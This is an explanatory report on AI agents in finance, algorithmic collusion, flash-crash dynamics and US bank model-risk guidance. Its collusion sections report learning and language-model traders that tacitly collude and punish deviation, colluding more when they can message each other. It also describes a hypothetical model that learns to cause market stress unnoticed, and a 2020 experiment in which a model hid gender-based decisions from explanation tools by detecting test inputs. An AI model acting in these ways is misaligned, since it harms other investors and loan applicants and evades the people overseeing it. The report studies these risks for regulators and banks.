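Barton and colleagues' study has the advantage that some of the trading used real money. For 21 days, 3,505 agents traded their users' funds in 12 highly speculative cryptocurrencies, and 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. However, a 2.3% fee on every trade made profit difficult, and all the agents used the same model. The study also recorded borrowing and forced closures in a later group of agents, which mostly traded pretend money at live prices. The results from both groups provide little evidence of how an agent would perform at a bank, with professional supervision and less volatile assets.

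Payments have had less attention. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, tested OpenAI's o3 model as a bank's cash manager. In the simplest scenario, the model had $10 available, two $1 payments waiting and a possible urgent $10 payment to come. It held back the small payments in all ten runs. It gave its most common answer in nine of ten runs in a second scenario, with an expected incoming payment, and in eight of ten in a third, with several periods and borrowing costs.

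Aldasoro and Desai conclude that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management. But a model that gives the same answer in ten out of ten trials could still give a different one up to 26% of the time, and consistent answers can rest on unsound reasoning. In their third scenario, the model set aside $5 and relied on two incoming payments of $5, each 99% likely, to help cover a probable urgent payment of $10. It estimated the chance of having to borrow at 0.00045, after considering the case where both incoming payments failed. But the failure of either one would have left it short, so the chance was about 0.018, 40 times as high.

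Setting aside $5 was probably still cheaper than setting aside $10, so a test that checked only the answer would have missed the mistake. With larger sums or less reliable incoming payments, the same mistake could be expensive. The experiment used short written scenarios rather than a live payment system, where other banks would also be deciding when to pay.

### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

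The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason to doubt that testing can prevent every failure. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts of the system affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't step in. Adding safety devices may not solve the problem, since each is another part that can interact with the rest.

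Barton and colleagues describe a small example of such an interaction. Their platform could attach an order to each new position that would automatically close it if losses grew too large. These orders were subject to a quota, and when an agent reached it, the system returned an error and did not try again. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions went without protection. The agent, the protective order and the quota might each have passed if tested separately.

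Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, took a more hopeful view. They studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control centres and the crews of aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, keep spare capacity and treat small errors as warnings. In an emergency, they let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank, so even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing.

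The two views are partly compatible, because an accident can be unavoidable in the long run and still be very rare. Whether a bank can copy what the successful organisations do matters more. Carrier crews learn by repetition, on equipment that changes slowly. A bank's staff may have only months to get used to an agent before the supplier replaces the underlying model, and no one can step in during the 100 milliseconds that a card payment allows. But a bank can often loosen the coupling in ways that a nuclear plant can't, such as by holding a large transfer for an hour, capping the total an agent may pay out in a day, or refunding a customer afterwards.

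Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, apply similar ideas to AI in finance, arguing that validating a system once, before use, is not enough if its behaviour can change and is partly random. The experiments with agents support this argument. But they go too far when they call such systems "impossible to regulate or govern" by traditional model risk management, because some aspects of an agent's behaviour are much easier to predict than others. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain, the average share of its money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by 30.3 percentage points on average. The instruction reduced the agent's largest losses but did not improve its choice of stocks.

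## What happens when many learning systems trade in the same market?

A firm can test its trading system alone, but in the market the system will interact with other firms' systems, some of which also learn. Systems that are each sound can together cause harm in two ways. They may tacitly collude, keeping prices away from the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. They may also all react to an event in the same way at once, turning a modest fall in prices into a crash. The evidence for collusion comes almost entirely from simulations. Automated trading has already made real crashes worse, though with simpler software than today's learned systems.

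### How Q-learning works

Most of the collusion experiments use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and comes to favour those that have paid off. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each possible action. Each cell holds a Q-value, which is an estimate of the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that state. After every round, the algorithm corrects one cell:

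new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *s* is the state the algorithm was in, *a* is the action it took and π is the profit it received. The next state is *s′*, and max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest Q-value in that state's row, which is the estimated value of the best next action, *a′*. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the old estimate.

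Suppose a cell holds the value 10, the round brings a profit of 2, and the best value in the next state is 11. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, the new value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.95 × 11), or about 10.25. The δ term makes collusion possible, because an action that earns a lot today can still get a low Q-value if it tends to lead to states with poor profits.

The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes it picks one at random to learn about actions it would otherwise neglect. It does this less often over time. The rule does not explicitly include competitors, whose behaviour matters only through its effect on profits and states.

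### Two sellers that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two of these algorithms compete as sellers in a simulated market. In each round, both simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, with a memory of only the two prices from the round before. Each algorithm's table therefore covered 225 possible states and had 3,375 cells, one for each price in each state.

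To measure the result, they calculated how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what each seller earns when no seller could gain in a single round by changing its price. The monopoly profit is what each would earn if they set prices jointly. Δ measures where the actual profit falls between the two, from 0 at the competitive profit to 1 at the monopoly profit. Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of random exploration. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

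High profits do not prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The researchers therefore waited until both algorithms had settled and forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other algorithm cut its price in the next round, and then both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first algorithm's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

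Economists call this response a punishment, but the algorithms were only choosing the price with the highest Q-value, which was a low price after a cut. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, neither could respond to a cut, and most of the extra profit disappeared.

### Collusion in a simulated securities market

Unlike a web shop, which can look up its rival's price, a trader sees only a market price that moves with everybody's orders, including those of people trading for unrelated reasons. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning systems could still collude under these conditions in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

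Their simulated market has four kinds of participant. Speculators (two in the basic version) know what an asset will be worth at the end of the round. Noise traders buy and sell at random. "Information-insensitive" investors, such as pension funds that want a hedge, buy more when the price is below its usual level, regardless of news. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding the asset against the risk of mispricing it. The asset then pays out and a new round begins.

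The speculators profit from the gap between the price and the true value, but their own orders narrow it. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If the two speculators compete, each buys four units. The price rises by $8, which leaves a profit of $4 a unit, or $16 each. If both bought only three units, the price would rise by $6 and each would earn $18. But if one buys three, the other can earn the most, $20.25, by buying 4.5, which leaves the first with $13.50. Each therefore has a reason to buy more than three units, even though both earn less when both do so.

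Q-learning speculators learned to hold back anyway, and they did so by two different mechanisms.

The first was learned punishment, which emerged when there was little noise trading and information-insensitive investors had a strong presence. The last price then shows fairly clearly how heavily the speculators traded. If the price had moved only moderately towards the asset's value, both algorithms traded cautiously again. If it had moved too far, both traded aggressively for about two rounds, at a cost to themselves, before returning to caution.

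Dou and colleagues checked this by adding unexpected orders of various sizes. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on later trading, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about the same response, as expected from a trigger. When they removed the last price from what the algorithms could observe, the extra profit fell to zero. This is good evidence that punishment caused the extra profit, at least in the simulation.

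The second mechanism was a learning bias that all the speculators shared, which appeared when noise trading was heavy or information-insensitive investors were scarce. Sometimes an aggressive order coincides with a wave of random orders in the same direction, and the speculator loses a lot of money. The algorithm then gives that action a very low Q-value and stops choosing it, so it never collects the results that would correct the estimate. If good luck makes an action look too profitable, the algorithm keeps repeating it until its Q-value comes back down. Aggressive orders have the most variable results, so the algorithms wrongly abandon them most often. Every speculator ends up too cautious, and each benefits from the others' mistake. The speculators did not punish each other in this case. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more heavily, it took profit from the other,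 which did not respond.

In the low-noise market, Δ averaged about 0.75, but profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a full cartel of two speculators doesn't earn much more than two competitors. In the example above, the cartel earns $18 instead of $16, or 12.5% more.

The speculators' gains came from other investors. In one low-noise simulation, each speculator earned about 54 units a round and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108, most of which they would have lost under competition too. Prices also became less useful to everyone else. In the example, the price reflects $8 of the $12 of good news under competition, but only $6 under a cartel. In the simulations, more collusion by either mechanism went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, meaning it was harder for others to trade without moving the market.

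The two mechanisms need different remedies. Limiting an algorithm's memory might prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the learning bias.

### Whether this counts as collusion

The columnist Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), because colluding means having a secret agreement and the abstract by Dou and colleagues rules out any agreement or intent. He has a point about the ordinary meaning, and American antitrust enforcement also looks mainly for communication or shared intent. But the other investors in the simulation are worse off whatever the behaviour is called. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour: the speculators earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain for a while, at the others' expense, by abandoning the pattern.

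Calvano and colleagues use a stricter definition of collusion that requires rewards and punishments, so the learning bias would not qualify. The distinction matters because an outcome that rests on a shared mistake is probably easier to disrupt than one enforced by punishment. In the example, a newcomer with a better algorithm could earn more by buying 4.5 units instead of three, and would not be punished for it. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard algorithms that perform badly.

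In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues replied that no speculator would want a better algorithm, since its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This is not very convincing, because it assumes that firms will hold back for their common good, which is the behaviour that needs explaining. Trading firms also spend heavily to gain small advantages over one another. A more plausible reason for the bias to last is that firms may build on similar underlying models without noticing the similarity.

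### Whether real systems would have time to learn it

In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price every minute would need more than a year and a half to complete that many rounds, with the same rival and the same kind of customers throughout. Dou and colleagues' speculators took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second of the American trading day, that is about 3.5 to 8,500 years. The asset's true value also becomes known at the end of each round, which rarely happens every second in a real market. Both teams describe their work as a proof of concept.

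Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before the algorithms settle. Dou and colleagues add that firms often train such systems in simulated markets before using them, so the learning doesn't have to happen in real time. Each of their experiments ran 1,000 sessions and took at most six hours on a large computing cluster.

An algorithm trained in advance may have learned to cooperate with its training partner, but it will later face algorithms it did not train with. In earlier tests, collusion faded when researchers paired algorithms that had not trained together, and returned only after roughly 40,000 rounds. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether firms would choose collusive algorithms in the first place. Each of two simulated sellers picked a type of pretrained algorithm and a rule for how it should adapt during play.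 The researchers looked for pairs of choices where neither seller could do better by changing only its own.

When the sellers had equal costs, at least one such stable pair led to collusion for every family of algorithm tested, including language models. With Q-learning, collusion weakened when the sellers played for fewer rounds, and unequal costs suppressed it substantially. Calvano and colleagues had found that unequal costs made less difference, with Δ falling only from 0.85 to 0.71 even when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. But their two algorithms had identical settings, whereas Luo and colleagues let each seller choose its own. Real trading firms differ in costs, data and speed, so the newer result is probably the better guide, although it comes from a pricing game and not a securities market.

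Language models may need much less time to reach high prices, because they don't start with an empty table. In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, set prices in a market like Calvano's. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Luo and colleagues found that language-model agents with a more collusive history before the game tended to return to collusion, even after an opponent had exploited them.

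Agrawal and colleagues tested language models as sellers in a simulated double auction, where buyers and sellers post offers continuously, as on a stock exchange. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, reports that collusion increased when the sellers could message each other, that it varied between models, and that instructions about oversight or urgency changed the sellers' behaviour. A firm could therefore affect the risk of collusion through its choice of model and prompt, perhaps without knowing it.

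Not every simulation produces collusion. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) studied learning systems that continuously offer to buy and sell an asset. Among profit-seeking rivals, one adaptive system won a dominant share of the market by adjusting its quotes, which looks more like competition than collusion. The outcome evidently depends on the type of market and on what each system is trained to maximise.

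### What real markets show about collusion

Human traders have sustained something close to tacit collusion in a real securities market. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more.

The closest real-world evidence on algorithms comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed only with each other, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. They had to infer which stations used the software from changes in pricing patterns, and they could not see how it worked.

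The evidence from trading is much thinner. Dou and colleagues note that Gary Gensler, when he chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. This is a well-placed official's assertion, not a documented case. Collusion would be hard to detect, since a system may trade cautiously because it is colluding or because its owner dislikes risk. A firm that examines only its own system can't easily tell the difference. Kurshan and colleagues therefore propose that regulators run software that looks for collusive patterns across many firms.

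### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading systems can also harm one another without learning anything, because each system's orders change the prices the others face. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studies this effect among learning systems that each have to sell a large holding in pieces. A much simpler program with the same job helped start the 2010 Flash Crash, the best-known crash in automated trading.

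The staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the crash in a joint report in September 2010. Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

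High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. At about 2:41 they began reselling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, and because the fund's program sold in proportion to volume, it sold faster too. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. By then, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover.

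The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it left few buyers. Some orders were then filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

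The official account of the crash does not depend on any system having learned. The fund's program followed a fixed rule. Some high-frequency traders may have used models fitted to data, but these were not modern learned systems acting on their own. The crash shows that reasonable-looking programs can interact badly, but not whether learning makes this more or less likely. The official account was also incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing deceptive orders in the same market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much his orders contributed is still disputed.

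### Shared models and faster reactions

In 2010, different programs amplified one another's effects. If many firms used the same learned model, their systems might also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of 100 funds has a 5% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, an average of five will sell each day, and more than 15 will sell on fewer than one day in 10,000. If all 100 follow the same model, the average is still five, but on one day in 20 every fund sells. A regulator that examined any single fund would see the same 5% in both cases.

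The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) describes how firms might take similar positions because they rely on the same few outside models or data sets, or independently arrive at similar designs. Those that had borrowed to invest might then have to sell together when prices fell, each without allowing for the effect of the others' sales. The report also describes how a model might learn that it profits from market stress, and then act to make such stress more likely without its managers intending or noticing this.

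In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that with AI, a crisis that once took days or weeks might unfold in minutes or hours. When a shock hits, a bank can hold its investments and keep lending, or it can sell and withdraw. Holding on makes sense if others do the same, but if they are going to sell, the first to sell loses least. In their view, AI systems would face the same choice and make it much faster, leaving central banks less time to lend to institutions in trouble. Similar models and data would also make the systems more likely to choose the same way.

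By the same reasoning, AI could calm markets most of the time. If the systems all predicted that a shock was survivable, they would buy while prices were low, which would limit the fall. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect smaller price movements in normal times but more extreme ones in crises. If they are right, several quiet years would be poor evidence that the market was safe.

Experiments from 2026 offer some support for parts of this argument. Barton and colleagues' cryptocurrency agents favoured whichever assets appeared on a short list, so thousands of agents shown the same list could end up buying the same asset. In Wang's replay of the 2020 crash, the agents sold most of their stocks as the market fell. Those sales could not affect the historical prices, but if many large funds had used similar agents, their selling would have pushed prices down further. Neither study measured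 such an effect on a market.

The Bank of England also gave reasons why AI might make markets more stable. Better risk management could leave fewer firms with debts that force them to sell, and more customised investment products could make portfolios less alike. The high-frequency traders and hedge funds it spoke to for the 2025 analysis mostly built their own models and kept people involved in decisions. That makes a crash caused by one shared trading model less likely for now, although separately built models can still behave alike if firms train them on the same price history.

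## How do banks manage the risk that a model is wrong?

Banks limit model risk by keeping a list of their models, rating how much depends on each one, and having people who did not build a model check it for faults before and during use. These steps can catch errors earlier and limit their cost, but they cannot guarantee that a model is right. American banks follow guidance that regulators issued in 2011 and rewrote in April 2026, but the new version does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

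### The American guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the 2011 guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 and withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

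SR 26-2 still covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications. Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets uses a scorecard to decide on personal loans, adding up points for 12 facts about each applicant. Its lending team wants to switch to a gradient-boosting model with 300 inputs. The example is invented, but its steps follow the guidance and common practice.

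### From proposal to rating

The team first writes down the model's purpose, which is to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will fall 90 days behind within a year. This determines what everyone tests later. If the marketing department starts using the scores to choose whom to offer a credit card, it will be relying on a model that nobody has tested for that purpose. The agencies advise further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use like this.

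The team then enters the model in the inventory, the bank's list of models in use or under development. An entry might name the model's owner, its data sources, its known weaknesses and any other models that use its output. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies want enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together, but they don't prescribe the contents. If the same credit-bureau file feeds the loan model, the model that sets credit limits and the model that forecasts losses, one error in the file affects all three.

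Next, the bank rates the model on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, including its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. The bank uses judgement to assess purpose, and generally treats a model that manages financial risk or helps to meet a regulatory requirement as riskier than one that does neither.

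| Model | Inherent risk | Exposure | Purpose | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New loan model | High | $2 billion of loans | Controls credit risk | Full validation, close monitoring |
| Old scorecard | Low | $2 billion of loans | Controls credit risk | Full but quicker validation |
| Model that picks readers for a newsletter | High | Very small | Marketing | List it and watch for wider use |

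The simple scorecard therefore needs more attention than the complicated newsletter model.

None of these factors is directly about operational control. A model that advises loan officers and one that refuses applicants by itself could get the same rating if both covered the same $2 billion of loans. A sensible bank would rate the second one higher, since no loan officer could catch a wrong score. SR 26-2 allows the higher rating, because it also lists a model's use among the influences on risk, but does not require it.

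### The developers' tests

The developers train the model on a random 70% of the loans from 2021 to 2023 and hold back the other 30% for an out-of-sample test. They also hold back all loans from 2024 for an out-of-time test. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing would score 0.50 and a perfect ranking would score 1.00.

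| Loans | Old scorecard | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023, used for training | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 2021 to 2023, held back | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 2024, held back | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The new model's drop from 0.88 to 0.81 means it partly learned the quirks of particular loans, a problem called overfitting. The further drop to 0.77 probably reflects drift. The new model still ranks borrowers better than the scorecard, but its lead has shrunk from 0.07 to 0.04, so a bank that looked only at the out-of-sample test would expect too much from it. Neither test includes the applicants the bank refused because of the scorecard.

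### Independent validation

Developers who have spent months on a model want the bank to use it. SR 26-2 therefore calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. Without that influence, a validator could find a serious flaw a week before launch and be unable to get the launch postponed.

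The agencies give more weight to the rigour of the review than to the validators' position in the organisation. This lets a bank use a knowledgeable colleague from another team instead of a separate department. The risk is that the colleague reports to the same manager as the developers, and the guidance warns about conflicting incentives.

Validators first check conceptual soundness, which means whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. They might object that government support during the pandemic kept defaults unusually low in 2021, so the model has learned partly from conditions that may not return. They might also ask why the time of day someone applies should predict default. With the scorecard, they could read all 12 weights and question any that looked odd. Nobody can check hundreds of interacting decision trees that way, so the agencies accept that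 measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, may be more practical.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. About 200 should have defaulted, but 260 did. If defaults were independent, the number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of cases, so 260 suggests that the model underestimates the risk. But borrowers tend to default together when the economy weakens. The validators can check whether the scorecard's predictions were too low by a similar proportion. If they were, the economy is the more likely cause. The new model may still rank borrowers well and need only recalibration.

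A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or training data. The agencies still advise the bank to validate the model and keep checking its results.

A bank with an urgent business need can start using a model before validation is complete, provided that it tells users about the model's limitations and considers controls such as a cap on lending. Internal audit then checks whether the process was rigorous, without repeating the tests.

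### Explaining individual decisions

American law generally entitles applicants who are refused credit to know the main reasons. The bank can read these from a scorecard, but for the new model it needs a post-hoc explanation, a separate calculation that estimates how much each input contributed to a score.

SHAP, a widely used method for explaining a model's predictions, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 6%, and one applicant scores 17% because of low income and heavy overdraft use. SHAP estimates what the model would have predicted if one or both of these inputs had been typical.

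| Income | Overdraft use | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 5% |
| Applicant's | Typical | 7% |
| Typical | Applicant's | 11% |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 17% |

Overdraft use adds 6 points if income is typical (from 5% to 11%) and 10 points if income is low (from 7% to 17%). Its Shapley value is the average, 8 points. Low income adds 2 or 6 points, so its Shapley value is 4. The two values add up to the 12-point gap between the applicant and a typical customer.

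The bank would therefore give overdraft use as the main reason for refusing the loan. But if the applicant cut their overdraft use to a typical level, the model would still predict a risk of 7% and the bank would still refuse. The explanation correctly describes how the model reached the score, but it is poor advice on how to get a loan.

A more serious weakness comes from the substituted values. Real inputs are related, so replacing some of them can describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them may mean little. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a model that based its decisions about real people in a German credit data set on gender, but used a harmless input when it detected artificial cases. SHAP and a similar method called LIME then often gave the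 harmless input as the main reason. A bank's developers would seldom try to deceive their validators like this, but the experiment shows that a model can be unfair even when its explanation looks reassuring.

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most to the same prediction, and that the people using them had no agreed way to choose between them. So a bank could pick, perhaps without meaning to, the method that gives the least embarrassing explanation.

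Post-hoc explanations still help validators find faults. If the explanations showed that the time of day added 5 points to many people's risk, the validators would know what to investigate next.

### Approving a model that nobody can fully explain

The bank's model committee might approve the new model anyway, with compensating controls to limit the damage if it is wrong in ways nobody has noticed. The bank could cap the model's lending at $200 million in the first year. It could also keep running the old scorecard alongside the model and send an application to a loan officer whenever their results differ sharply. It could monitor results more often and stay ready to switch back to the scorecard.

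These controls reduce losses, but they don't give a refused applicant a better reason. The bank can address that more directly by restricting the model. For example, developers can require that a higher income never raises the predicted risk, which rules out some strange results in advance. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019 and argued that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to understand, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. She considers it a myth that simpler models are necessarily less accurate. At the invented bank, the complex model is better by only 0.04 on the most recent loans. The committee could reasonably ask for a simpler model with perhaps 30 inputs before accepting one with 300.

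A bank can also decide to keep its existing model. The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes a bank that tested a machine-learning model for trading, then postponed it and kept its older model. A single anonymous case can't show how often this happens, but it is useful because firms mostly publicise the models they adopt, and validation has little value if every model passes.

### Monitoring for drift

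Suppose the committee approves the loan model with a cap. The bank will not know for a year how many of the first month's borrowers fall 90 days behind. Until then, it can check whether new applicants still resemble those whose data the developers used to build the model.

A common tool for this is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides the scores into bins and compares the actual share of applicants in each bin with the share expected from the development data:

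PSI = sum over bins of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

The simplest version splits the original applicants into two bins, the riskier 50% and the safer 50%. Suppose 60% of this month's applicants fall in the riskier bin and 40% in the safer one.

- Riskier half: (0.60 − 0.50) × ln(0.60 / 0.50) = 0.018
- Safer half: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022

The index is the total, about 0.04. In each line the two factors have the same sign, so an increase in one bin can't cancel out a decrease in another.

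Analysts conventionally treat a value below 0.1 as stable, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model above 0.25, though some use 0.2 as the upper limit. These thresholds do not come from SR 26-2 or from any calculation of what a shift would cost the bank. In the two-bin example, the riskier half would have to reach about 66% of applicants before the index passed 0.1. If 6% of borrowers in the riskier half default and 2% in the safer half, and the bank lends equally readily to both, the move to 60/40 raises defaults by a tenth, from 4.0% to 4.4% of loans, while the index stays below 0.1.

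The index also depends on the number of applicants. With ten bins and only 100 applicants a month, random variation alone would produce an average index of about 0.09 and push it past 0.1 in roughly one month in three. With 100,000 applicants, the average from chance would be about 0.0001, so a value of 0.04 would almost certainly reflect a real change. A bank that uses the same alarm levels for a small product and a large one will get too many alarms for the small product and too few for the large one.

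The index also misses some kinds of drift. If employers start cutting staff, applicants may have the same incomes and debts as before but be more likely to default. Their scores would not change, so the index would stay near zero. The index also comes to 0.04 whether the riskier half grows to 60% or shrinks to 40%. The bank therefore also needs to track outcomes, starting with early signs such as borrowers missing one of their first three payments.

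If the model no longer performs as expected, the bank can recalibrate it, rebuild it or add an overlay, which is a manual correction to the output. For example, the bank might raise every predicted default rate by a fifth until it has enough data for a new version. Overlays are quick to apply, but a bank that keeps adding them ends up relying on its staff's judgement while appearing to rely on a model.

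### Replacement and retirement

After a few years, the team proposes a successor, which goes through the same steps and has to beat the current model, now the champion. Smaller changes to a model may also need approval, under rules that vary between countries.

The bank can't simply delete the old model. Customers may complain about loans the model refused, and the bank needs its version, inputs and documentation to reconstruct those decisions. Other models may also depend on the old one. For example, the loss forecast may use its scores. If a score of 700 means a 3% risk of default in the old model but 5% in the new one, the forecast will be wrong from the day of the switch, even though nobody has changed it. The inventory should show this dependence if the bank has kept it up to date.

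### Who and what the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it can be relevant to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

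The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for it. If a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes the income figure to the loan model, the guidance therefore covers only the loan model, even though a misread payslip could lead to a wrong refusal just as a bad score could. Validators can still check the income figures, because the quality of a model's inputs is part of its inherent risk.

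In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon issue a request for information about model risk management, especially how banks use AI, including agents. Such a request creates no new rules, as The Daily Record (2026) noted, but it helps the agencies decide whether to act. They had apparently not issued it by early December. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists none up to 2 December, although the agencies could have published it elsewhere. In a separate project, the agencies asked for comments on proposed guidance about outside suppliers and gave banks more time to reply, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

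*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three American regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) described a set of AI questions and risk tiers that examiners may now use at state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks. These tools could matter most to smaller banks, to which SR 26-2 seldom applies.

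On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC uses this term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and it suggests classifying them by the consequences of failure, their power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. The OCC points out that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework addresses operational control more directly than SR 26-2 does.

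Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the framework also treats some principles of model risk management as useful for these systems, with changes for random output and for models that suppliers continuously update. But the law firm stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or requirements for banks. The framework applies only to the OCC's examiners, so a bank under another regulator may get different questions.

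### Whether the change loosens supervision

Supporters see SR 26-2 as a way to spend less time on paperwork and more on important models. The Consumer Bankers Association, or CBA (2025), had asked for risk-based guidance that was more open to innovation. The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of its effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". In May, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve argued that guidance should not stop banks from trying new tools. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that the old guidance was about the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models at all.

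Reviewing models could be a considerable burden. Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year, whereas under SR 26-2 the timing can vary. Suppose a bank has 600 models and 12 validators who each work 220 days a year. If they divided their time equally, each model would get about four days. If they spent 80% of it on the 100 most material models, each of those would get about 21 days and the others about one. For a complicated loan model, having 21 days instead of four could determine whether anyone notices the unusual defaults of 2021.

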